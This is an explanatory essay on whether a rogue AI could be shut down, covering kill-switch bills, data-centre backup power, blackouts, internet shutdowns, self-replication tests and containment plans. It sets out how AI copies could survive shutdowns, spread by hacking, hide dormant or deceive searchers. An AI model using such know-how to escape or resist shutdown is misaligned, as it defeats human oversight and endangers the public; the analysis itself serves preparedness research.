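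According to The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had opposed an earlier PJM proposal to cut their power and suggested voluntary arrangements instead. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan, probably PJM's, to give data centres more responsibility during shortages, as Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*. Regular cut-offs would have given utilities and data centres some practice, but would not have tested a real shutdown, because the servers would have kept running on diesel.

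Colgan and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, though they admit that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. This caveat could matter more than all the legal problems, because cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Cutting the power to the building where an AI agent's model runs might leave the agent working elsewhere with a different model, so it may not need to move its own. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that gives the model its instructions and memory. The harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines, and the agent can switch to another company's model when the one it is using becomes unavailable.

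### Who may order a stop

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The bill would require developers to keep a means of shutdown and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that a company would disable or throttle some of its own technical processes rather than flip a physical switch.

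The bill had stalled by late September. On 16 September an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed in the Senate, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, and eight days later the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill of the same name in the House. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* notes that Democrats now control both chambers. That may help, since some Senate Republicans oppose kill-switch bills. However, any bill that the old Congress leaves unfinished lapses in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

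Opponents argue that the switch itself is dangerous, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A switch that can stop a widely used AI is a tempting target, since an attacker who reached it could disrupt every business that relied on the AI.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider, among other options, a kill switch for advanced AI. Almost two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required one.

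In September, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The argument in his headline is that a British switch would do nothing about superintelligent AI built in the United States. That is a reasonable objection to a switch for the most advanced models, which are mostly American, but Britain could still use one against AI running in its own data centres.

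Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would then stop it. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would at least require developers to keep a working means of shutdown. But shutdown by the developer is the third rung, which has already failed in the colocation example. An official with clear authority to order a shutdown would still need to know which utility to call, what legal grounds to give it, and who would deal with the generators. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September, comes closer to addressing the practical side, since it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for controlling AI agents.

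Many companies that use AI agents are also unprepared to shut them down. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

When grid power fails, batteries take over within milliseconds. They usually last between five and fifteen minutes, which gives the diesel generators ample time to start and take the load. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel and nothing breaks. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two. The whole sequence is automatic, so it would work just as well if a government cut the power.

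A grid fault in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, accidentally tested how they respond to a power disturbance. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. Backup systems at about 60 data centres disconnected from the grid, and 1,500 MW of demand, about as much as Boston uses, disappeared almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, found that no power plant had failed. Many of the battery systems counted the dips, switched to backup power after the third one in a minute, and stayed on it until staff reconnected them by hand.

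In 2026 a power line went down outside Washington, and 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand moved to backup power in about 30 seconds, twice as much as in 2024. According to Scott's news brief, the source of these figures, the grid took 11 minutes to settle and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. The brief's byline suggests that an AI wrote much of it, so the details may be unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events, probably those of 2024 and 2026, in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

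In both events the servers kept running and the grid was disrupted, which is a problem for anyone planning to use the grid as a kill switch. Generation and demand must match at every moment, so when a large demand vanishes, voltage and frequency rise, and operators have to cut power plant output quickly to prevent a wider failure. In May 2026 NERC issued a warning at its highest level about data centres that drop off the grid without notice, as Roberts (2026) discusses in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*. A government that disconnected every large data centre in Virginia at once would cause the problem NERC warned about, so it would have to disconnect them in stages, which would take longer.

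A power cut would stop some sites at once. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Atlanta AI site, where the grid is very reliable, had no generators or battery backup for the AI chips. Training a model is easier to interrupt than serving customers, because a company can save its progress and resume later. Cutting the power would therefore work better on some of the largest training sites than on the ordinary data centres that serve the public.

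### Forty tankers

At most other sites, the servers can run only as long as the diesel lasts. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MW and has enough fuel for 48 hours, or 4,800 megawatt-hours of electricity. A large generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours out of a litre of diesel, so the site has to store about 1.2 million litres, enough to fill 40 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. To keep going after that, it needs another tanker every 72 minutes. A site ten times as big needs one roughly every seven minutes.

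Few places could keep up diesel deliveries like that for long, and officials could block them without touching the grid. Officials who only cut the grid connection or only blocked fuel would probably fail. Diesel suppliers and their drivers would therefore need instructions too, but the proposals in Congress concentrate on AI developers.

The fuel would last 48 hours if the site kept using all its power. If whoever controlled the site turned off most of the servers and cut its use to 1 MW, the same 1.2 million litres would last 200 days. That is enough power for roughly 80 servers that can each run a copy of a large model. In practice the site might not last that long, because generators need maintenance and diesel degrades in storage. Still, a blockade alone would cut the AI to about a hundredth of its former computing power within days but would not shut it down. People would then have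 to go into the building and switch off the remaining servers, or use force if necessary.

The delays in tracing an agent and shutting it down add up. OpenAI took 11 days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If it had then needed a day to get a court order and two more days for a blockaded site to run out of diesel, the agents would have had two weeks. OpenAI avoided the extra three days because it owned the machines and could stop the test itself. If an agent is running in somebody else's building, two weeks could easily be long enough for it to set up elsewhere.

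### Sites that make their own power

Diesel is a stopgap, but a growing number of data centres plan to generate their own electricity all the time, mainly because connecting to the grid can take years. The research firm Cleanview counts 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate their own power, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. Most of these would presumably use the grid as well. Occam Edge, which analyses infrastructure risks, tracks 12 projects that would rely mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for its new sites, according to TechRadar.

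Axios quotes the energy investor Jigar Shah, who calls these projects "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicts that much of the capacity won't materialise. But any site that does get built this way would have no grid connection, or could run without one, so the sixth rung would be useless against it.

People could still stop a data centre that runs on its own gas turbines by cutting off its gas. A large site can't store much gas and usually depends on a pipeline, so closing a valve would have roughly the same effect as opening a circuit breaker at a site on the grid. New Mexico's top land official recently rejected a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI, but that was an ordinary planning decision made before the campus had opened. In an emergency, officials would need a legal power to shut off gas that is already flowing. Diesel generators may also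 keep a site running through a short interruption. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, it ran on its backup generators.

On-site generating equipment also wears out. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, and almost all said the strain on equipment was evident. When thousands of chips train a model together, their demand can jump or collapse in a fraction of a second. Turbines have cracked, and the cranks of small gas engines have broken off. According to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, off-grid sites rely on many of the same vulnerable components as sites on the grid. An AI with its own turbines would probably outlast one on diesel by months, but it would still need people to supply and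 fit parts.

### Cutting off a whole region

Officials who could not find the right building might consider cutting power to the whole region around it. No government has tried this against an AI, but the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 suggests what would happen. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose out of control, protective systems disconnected power plants, and within half a minute mainland Spain and Portugal, with more than 50 million people, lost grid power. Trains stopped between stations and card payments failed. Press reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, including a family poisoned by fumes from a household generator and people whose breathing equipment stopped. The Portuguese operator restored its transmission network after about 12 hours, and the Spanish operator after nearly 16.

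Data-centre operators in both countries reported few problems because their generators started as planned. But homes lost power and phone masts used up their batteries, so for much of that day hardly anyone could reach the working servers. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, measured a fall in traffic of about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal within five hours.

A data centre with 48 hours of diesel would have kept a rogue AI's servers running throughout the Spanish blackout. To shut the AI down, officials would have to cut the region's power for at least three times as long and block diesel deliveries too. Hospital generators use the same diesel, and many hospitals store only enough for a day or a few days, so any blockade would have to let their deliveries through.

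A regional power cut would work better against an AI spread across ordinary office and home computers. Most of these have no backup power and would stop almost at once, apart from laptops with charged batteries. When the power returned, the computers would come back on, along with any copies of the AI still stored on them.

### Restarting a dead grid

People would eventually have to restart the grid, which takes longer than shutting it down. Power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. Operators therefore begin with the few plants that can start without outside power, known as black-start plants. These are usually hydroelectric dams, which need little more than an open gate to start, or gas turbines started by a diesel engine.

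The operators use a black-start plant to power a line to a larger power station. Once that station is running, they connect customers one block at a time. If they connect too many at once, demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and the plants disconnect again. Demand is hard to predict because fridges and heaters across a neighbourhood all switch on together after hours without power. When several of these small grids are running steadily, operators synchronise and connect them.

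Spain restored its grid with help from its neighbours. A line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco followed 20 minutes later. Portugal relied at first on its own two black-start plants, a dam and a gas-fired station. If governments shut down the grid across a whole continent, no country could draw power from a neighbour. Britain's rules are a rough guide to what grid planners consider achievable without outside help. By the end of 2026, the operator must be able to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all of it within five days.

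Those targets are based on engineers being able to trust their phones and control screens, as the Spanish and Portuguese engineers could. After a seizure, engineers might have to check each control computer before using it, while the batteries that operate the substation switches ran down. The longer the region stayed dark, the more substations would need a crew to bring a portable generator. An outage that officials had planned to last three days could last considerably longer.

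### Weeks without power

Longer outages kill many more people. In February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered rolling blackouts during a severe freeze to keep the grid from collapsing completely. Some Texans had no power for days, and more than 200 people died, according to The Independent. The cold contributed to many of those deaths, so a similar outage in mild weather would probably kill fewer.

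Hurricane Maria left almost all of Puerto Rico without electricity in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than expected died over the following six months, out of a population of about 3.3 million. At the same rate, about 50,000 people would die in an area with 55 million, roughly the population of mainland Spain and Portugal. The comparison is crude because the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads. But Puerto Rico received generators, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, and a region that shut itself down to stop an AI might have to compete for them with other regions that had done the same.

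In 2011, the German parliament's technology assessment office reported that after only a few days of a wide-area blackout, the authorities would be unable to guarantee vital supplies. Water pumps stop, petrol stations can't pump fuel, and phones fail when people most need to call for help. The office thought a general collapse would then be very hard to prevent. Officials who kept a region dark for weeks would therefore have to be confident that the AI would otherwise kill more people than the blackout. Any data centre with gas turbines and a working pipeline could keep running during the blackout.

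## Would copies survive a shutdown of machines or of the internet?

A regional blackout would not stop copies of the AI outside the region. For this reason, people who doubt that anyone could unplug a rogue AI often argue that some copy will survive and spread again. Whether it could spread depends on what resources it has left.

### What a surviving copy needs

A copy needs four things to act: its weights, hardware with enough memory to run them, electricity, and some way to affect the world, such as a network connection, money or a person who will do what it asks. The weights are the easiest to keep. A disk in a drawer can hold a large model for years without using power, so nobody would find it by looking for unusual electricity use. But the copy could not run until a person or a program loaded it onto suitable hardware.

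There doesn't seem to be a published count of the places that could run a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a database of more than 500 clusters of AI chips and supercomputers, last updated in March 2026. The clusters vary enormously in size. State of AI's *Compute Index*, which an investor compiles, includes a system in Singapore with 352 chips and Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's AI company, with 200,000. Even if each copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 needed 16 chips, the Singapore system could run about 20 copies and Colossus 1 about 12,500.

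Many machines that could run a copy are too small to count as clusters. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had more computing power than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That many H100s would fill about 1.9 million servers of eight chips each. A copy of a leading model may need several linked servers, but even at ten servers per copy, the world could run about 190,000 copies at once.

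Private companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, though companies and countries report their clusters unevenly. In 2019 a group of governments could have shut down a large part of the world's capacity by switching off their own computers and those of their universities. They would now have to persuade or compel companies to do most of the switching off.

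Ordinary computers can run only smaller models. The best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Such a small gap would give a rogue AI millions of possible hosts, but the comparison relies mostly on test questions and users' ratings, which probably overstate small models' abilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, cites a gap of about four months between open and closed models on an index of such tests. The gap was eight months on a measure of how long a task a model can complete, and an AI rebuilding itself after a shutdown would need to complete long tasks.

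A rogue AI couldn't copy itself into one of these smaller models, either. It would have to instruct or train the small model to carry on in its place, and the result would be a different and weaker AI. The rogue AI would then have to make sure that the new AI shared its goals, which is a version of the problem its own developers had failed to solve.

### Can AIs already copy themselves?

A shutdown is more likely to leave copies behind if the AI has already spread. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, analysed this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper on last-resort measures, cites that analysis among the scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet.

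Tests since then have shown rapid progress on parts of the process. On 11 of AISI's replication tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to start a copy and keep it running.

A real attempt would have to get through every step in turn without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. The true figure for those models was probably lower, because the tests were simplified and the later steps were harder. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen none try to replicate unprompted, but its newest results are more than a year old.

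In 2026 Palisade Research, a security research lab, had AI agents break into other computers and install working copies of themselves there. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and each successful move took about 50 minutes. Crossing a border was no harder than moving within a region, but police would need four governments to cooperate to reach all the copies.

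The 81% figure comes from tests on computers with weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. The leading models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, about a fifteenth as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Qwen did copy itself, but no leading model in these tests showed that it could get its own weights out of its developer's computers, find somewhere big enough to run them and start itself there. The agents were also following instructions, so the results don't show whether an AI would try this unprompted.

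### A hundred sites

Suppose copies of a rogue AI are running at 100 sites, and people have a 99% chance of shutting down each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that no site survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one keeps running. In general, with *n* sites and a probability *r* of shutting down each one, the chance that none survives is *r*ⁿ.

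| Sites | Chance that none survives, at 99% reliability | At 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Whether copies survive depends heavily on how many sites run them. An AI that had just escaped might have found only a few places able to run it. The upper extreme might be 500 sites, roughly the number of clusters that Epoch AI lists. Developers also spread their own models across sites. Vox notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centres, though the operator can usually shut those copies down.

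The calculation also assumes that people get only one attempt. If they can tell which sites are still running, they can go back the next day. A second, independent attempt with the same reliability raises the chance that none of the 100 sites survives from 37% to 99%. Known failures are therefore much less dangerous than sites nobody knew about, which the shutdown would miss entirely. The calculation covers only the sites on a list, and an AI could survive because the list was incomplete.

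Shutdown failures are unlikely to be independent. If 100 sites each had an independent 1% chance of surviving a shutdown, the chance that none survived would be 37%. If all 100 shutdowns instead depended on a single order or piece of software with a 1% chance of failing, that chance would rise to 99%, but a failure would leave all 100 sites running. On average, one site survives in both cases. An AI trying to survive would make failure more likely by favouring the sites people were least likely to shut down, such as those in a country whose government refused to cooperate.

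### Growing back from one per cent

If 1% of the copies survive and their number doubles at a steady pace, they return to their original number after log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. Cutting the survivors to 0.1% adds only about 3.3 doublings. A more thorough shutdown would therefore gain little time unless it left no copies.

How much time that is depends on how fast the copies double. If they doubled once a week, they would be back to their earlier number in about 46 days. Palisade built a simulator that used its test results and assumed an unlimited supply of computers to break into. In the simulation, Anthropic's Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate the copies would recover in six hours. Palisade calls the simulated rate an upper limit, because a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips, and good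 defences would stop most of its attempts.

Copies of an AI can't keep doubling once they run out of hardware. A common model of growth with a ceiling is d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of copies, *r* is their growth rate without limits, and *K* is the number that the available hardware can run. Growth looks exponential while *N* is small and stops as *N* approaches *K*. Suppose an AI had 100,000 copies, a shutdown left 1,000, and the machines it could still reach had room for 5,000. It would stall after little more than two doublings, at 5% of its former size. Keeping hardware out of its reach would therefore have a lasting effect, while destroying copies but leaving the hardware available would set it back only briefly.

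Slammer, the fastest computer worm on record, was released in January 2003. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The spread slowed after about three minutes because the worm had clogged the network connections it was using, but within ten minutes it had infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable computers. Slammer was 376 bytes long. An AI model of 405 gigabytes is about a billion times as large and needs a powerful server rather than an ordinary one.

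Even a single surviving copy that never multiplied might do enormous harm if it had access to a bank's accounts or a power grid's controls. The doubling calculation is a guide only to how quickly an AI could get back to doing the work of thousands of people.

### Shutting down the global internet

If an AI spreads and coordinates through the internet, cutting the internet off might stop it from doing either. Vermeer asks whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice, with an AI already spreading worldwide and threatening catastrophe. He considers three approaches, which a government could combine: getting the main networks to stop carrying traffic, shutting down the directory of internet names, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.

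| Part of the internet | How many | Why an AI might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | About 200,000 | It could set up routes through smaller networks |
| Operators of the name directory's root servers | 12, with nearly 2,000 server locations | Stored copies of the directory last about a day, and numerical addresses work without it |
| Exchange points, where networks connect | Between about 1,000 and more than 1,500, depending on who counts | Large companies also connect their networks privately |
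| Submarine cables | More than 600, including planned ones | Satellites and links within each continent remain |

The internet is a network of networks, each run by an organisation such as a phone company, a university or Google. A small number of them, the backbone providers, carry traffic for the rest. If they all stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of these providers, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also treat a sudden mass withdrawal as a fault and reverse it.

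The domain name system is a directory that translates web addresses people can remember into the numbers that computers use. Vermeer considers it the easier target because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, people need the names far more than an AI would. Without the directory, most people's lookups would fail after about a day, while a program that had stored the numbers could carry on.

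Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to get around, but Vermeer judges a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost every government would have to agree. A partial disconnection might still help, since a few of the largest exchange points carry a disproportionate share of traffic and submarine cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents.

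A partial shutdown would slow copying much more than coordination. Sending 405 gigabytes of weights takes about five and a half minutes over a fibre connection of 10 gigabits a second, and nine hours over a satellite link of 100 megabits a second. Over a dial-up telephone line it would take nearly two years, but a short message to another copy would still arrive in under a second. If people managed to reduce the world's connections to very low speeds, a large AI might hardly be able to spread, but its existing copies could go on working together.

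Vermeer thinks all three approaches would at best contain the AI. Copies would continue to run wherever they had power, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. He also expects a shutdown without preparation to do massive economic damage and harm people who depend on services that run over the internet.

### What national shutdowns have cut off

Governments have often shut down the internet in their own countries, and they can do it quickly when a few licensed companies provide most of the connections. In January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, nearly all of Egypt's networks went offline within about half an hour and stayed off for five days. One smaller provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days, and some Egyptians got online by dialling foreign numbers over their landlines.

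Iran took about a day to cut its connections to the outside world in November 2019 and kept them down for roughly a week. It had built a national network on which domestic banks and other services could keep working. Such a network makes a shutdown easier for a government to sustain, but an AI already running on an Iranian server could have used it to reach Iranian banks. In September 2025 the Taliban cut off mobile phones as well as the internet in Afghanistan. The shutdown disrupted banks and flights, and the Taliban ended it after about two days.

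These governments wanted to stop their citizens from talking to each other and to foreigners. A few dial-up lines or smuggled satellite terminals didn't matter much to them, because most people had neither. A shutdown that blocks 95% of traffic is less effective against an AI that needs only one working route for its messages.

A country that cut itself off before the AI arrived would be better able to keep copies out. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke the only submarine cable connecting Tonga to the world, and the country relied on limited satellite links for about five weeks. Copying a large model to Tonga would have been very slow then. Countries are rarely cut off like this by accident, but one with only a few international cables could prepare to disconnect them and check everything that came in by satellite.

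### Vermeer's pessimism

Vermeer also assesses electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, and finds them too uncertain and destructive to be attractive. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to deal reliably with a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He therefore puts the most weight on prevention and on governments agreeing in advance how to act together.

Vermeer's assumptions make the problem about as hard as it could be. The AI in his scenario may be able to survive without human maintainers, so it is near the end of the physical stage. The United States has to act almost at once and without lengthy consultation. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, although he thinks they are probably a critical part of any response. If the AI still relied on rented servers and governments had rehearsed together, a partial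 internet shutdown might give people time to find the servers. Vermeer would probably not disagree, since he says that prior coordination could make other options available.

### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) explains that containment and eradication need different plans. He is a researcher at Wichita State University who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. He calls eradication "threat neutralization", and his main warning is that people who lift containment before completing eradication will be back where they started.

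His framework separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useless by definition in the second kind, so people have to make changes beforehand that keep control recoverable. He suggests, for example, that large power stations keep a shutdown mechanism that people operate physically and that no cyberattack can bypass. Robots could need regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment to keep working. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system can't argue away.

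Where recovery is possible, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from deliberate action by an AI. In an accident, several AI systems might interact so fast that people cannot keep up, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. Separating the systems stops the trouble, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers to halt trading. If someone tampered with a breaker, it should disconnect the system by default.

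If an AI is resisting, he recommends deliberate steps that officials authorise one at a time and maintain until they have verified that the threat is gone. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict essential infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, segmenting networks or disabling robots. In Class 2, officials shut down power and production on a wide scale and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, but it may have spread to consumer devices.

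An AI that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable computers. Gruetzemacher describes a short window before it has built up spare hardware, when fairly limited measures could be enough. His rule for choosing a class of measures seems likely to make officials miss this window. He suggests that each class becomes justified once the damage from the incident exceeds a threshold roughly equal to the damage the measures would do. Read literally, this means officials would wait until the AI had already done as much harm as a shutdown would. It would make more sense to compare the harm a shutdown would do with the harm they expect if they do nothing.

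### When is it safe to switch things back on?

After containment succeeded, the AI might be dormant, or it might still be running somewhere with no way to reach anything important. A dormant copy would be hard to detect because it does nothing. Gruetzemacher worries that an AI could prepare for defeat by hiding copies on ordinary household devices, ready to restart once people relaxed their precautions. He admits that a model spread over such devices might run very slowly. A copy that was still running could try to persuade or deceive the people looking for it.

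If attacks stopped, people would also be tempted to end the shutdown too soon, because the harm from keeping networks or power off would be obvious and would grow every day. But weeks without an attack would be weak evidence that the AI was gone, since a hidden AI could be just as quiet as an eradicated one. The model that OpenAI took nine days to find on its own computers was apparently not trying to hide.

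Gruetzemacher suggests ways to make waiting less harmful. People could restore the power but leave the networks disconnected, so that homes would have light and heat while any surviving copies remained cut off from each other. When computers came back on, they could start in a restricted "safe mode" so that people could check them before connecting them. Data centres might need special versions of this mode for AI. Somebody would have to write and distribute the software before the crisis, since people could hardly download it during one.

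Old computer worms show how long even a simple program can survive a determined effort to remove it. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Security companies, researchers and internet registries formed a working group that blocked most of the addresses from which infected machines were supposed to collect instructions. This contained the worm, and it never did the damage people had feared. But Microsoft was still detecting it on 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011, and researchers were finding it on hundreds of thousands a decade after it appeared.

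The remaining machines mostly belonged to people who didn't know they were infected or had never installed the fix. Conficker didn't adapt to what the defenders did, and anyone could download a free tool to remove it. An AI trying to survive would be a harder opponent. But Conficker took up almost no space and went unnoticed for years on ordinary computers, whereas a running copy of a frontier model would occupy at least one expensive server that somebody pays for. A search could probably find running copies of a large model much sooner than stored ones.

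### Sending programs after it

People could not check millions of devices by hand, so software would have to do much of the searching. Vermeer proposes two kinds of AI for this. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on each system and remove it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options in his paper, though they don't exist and he calls them highly speculative.

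A hunter AI restricted enough for people to control may lose to an opponent with no restrictions, but without those restrictions it may become a second rogue AI. Vermeer suggests that the hunter would have one important advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to rely on computing power from machines it had broken into. This would help only if the rogue AI had not already taken the data centres. He considers a built-in off switch desirable but perhaps optional for the vermin, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

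Vermeer describes releasing these tools first and then restricting the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading again. Gruetzemacher wants to cut off the AI's infrastructure first, because that acts faster, and then use the tools to finish the job. A tool released first would have to catch an AI that could still move freely. A tool released after a network shutdown could not reach the computers it was meant to clean unless people carried it to them or reconnected the networks a section at a time.

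Somebody has tried a crude version of this before. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster infected a large number of Windows computers. A few days later, an unknown author released another worm, Welchia, which spread to vulnerable machines, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It was set to remove itself in 2004. But its searches for new machines generated so much traffic that they clogged networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps, and the State Department had to suspend its system for checking visa applicants. Welchia was only a few kilobytes long, and Blaster did nothing to resist removal.

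According to Gruetzemacher, the surest method is to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely or to replace the networks and computers altogether. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's existence. Replacement would also depend on factories that are themselves full of computers. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry worm, which security researchers had largely stopped fifteen months earlier, got into the plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It arrived on a newly installed machine that nobody had scanned for viruses, and production at several plants stopped for up to three days.

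## What could people still run by hand?

Any measure that takes computers away from an AI also takes them away from the people who use them. How much work people would then have to do by hand depends on what they shut down. If they closed only the data centres that run AI, most organisations could go back to ordinary software, provided they had kept it. If they also cut off the internet, a hospital that stores its patient records in a distant data centre would have to keep records on paper.

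No country has given up its computers on purpose, but criminals, hostile hackers and one faulty software update have left large organisations without working ones. Organisations in Norway, Ireland, Romania and Mississippi switched off most of their own systems to stop an attack from spreading. These cases test, on a small scale, the last of the five assumptions behind "just unplug it", that people can live without the systems they disconnect.

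### When the computers stopped

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and disconnected substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies switched to manual operation, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* explains that substation staff had to step in by hand. Most customers had electricity again in under six hours and would have taken it for an ordinary winter outage, according to Kessler's *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* (2016). The attackers had also wrecked some of the equipment that linked control rooms to substations, so restoring automation took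 much longer than restoring power. Two months later, all three companies were still working under restrictions, according to an alert on the website of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya left the Danish shipping company Maersk, which carries about a fifth of the world's containers, without any IT for ten days. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe's account that staff and customers managed the traffic by hand, even though a Maersk ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers reached a port somewhere every 15 minutes. Meanwhile, other staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which Snabe said would normally take six months.

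In March 2019 the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro shut down its network to contain ransomware, malware that scrambles files until the victim pays. Executives texted photos of handwritten warning signs to managers around the world, and retired employees who knew the old paper system came back to help, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Briggs was writing for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. At one plant, customers texted in their orders, staff used old computers from a storeroom to print them, and salespeople put on safety gear and carried the forms to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*.

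The effects varied widely within the company. Smelters produced as normal with more manual work. The extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, was at half its capacity three days after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). By 26 March most of it had reached 70–80%, but its Building Systems unit was still almost at a standstill, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26*. Building Systems probably depended far more than the smelters on knowing who had ordered what, because it makes parts for particular buildings, while a smelter makes much the same metal every day.

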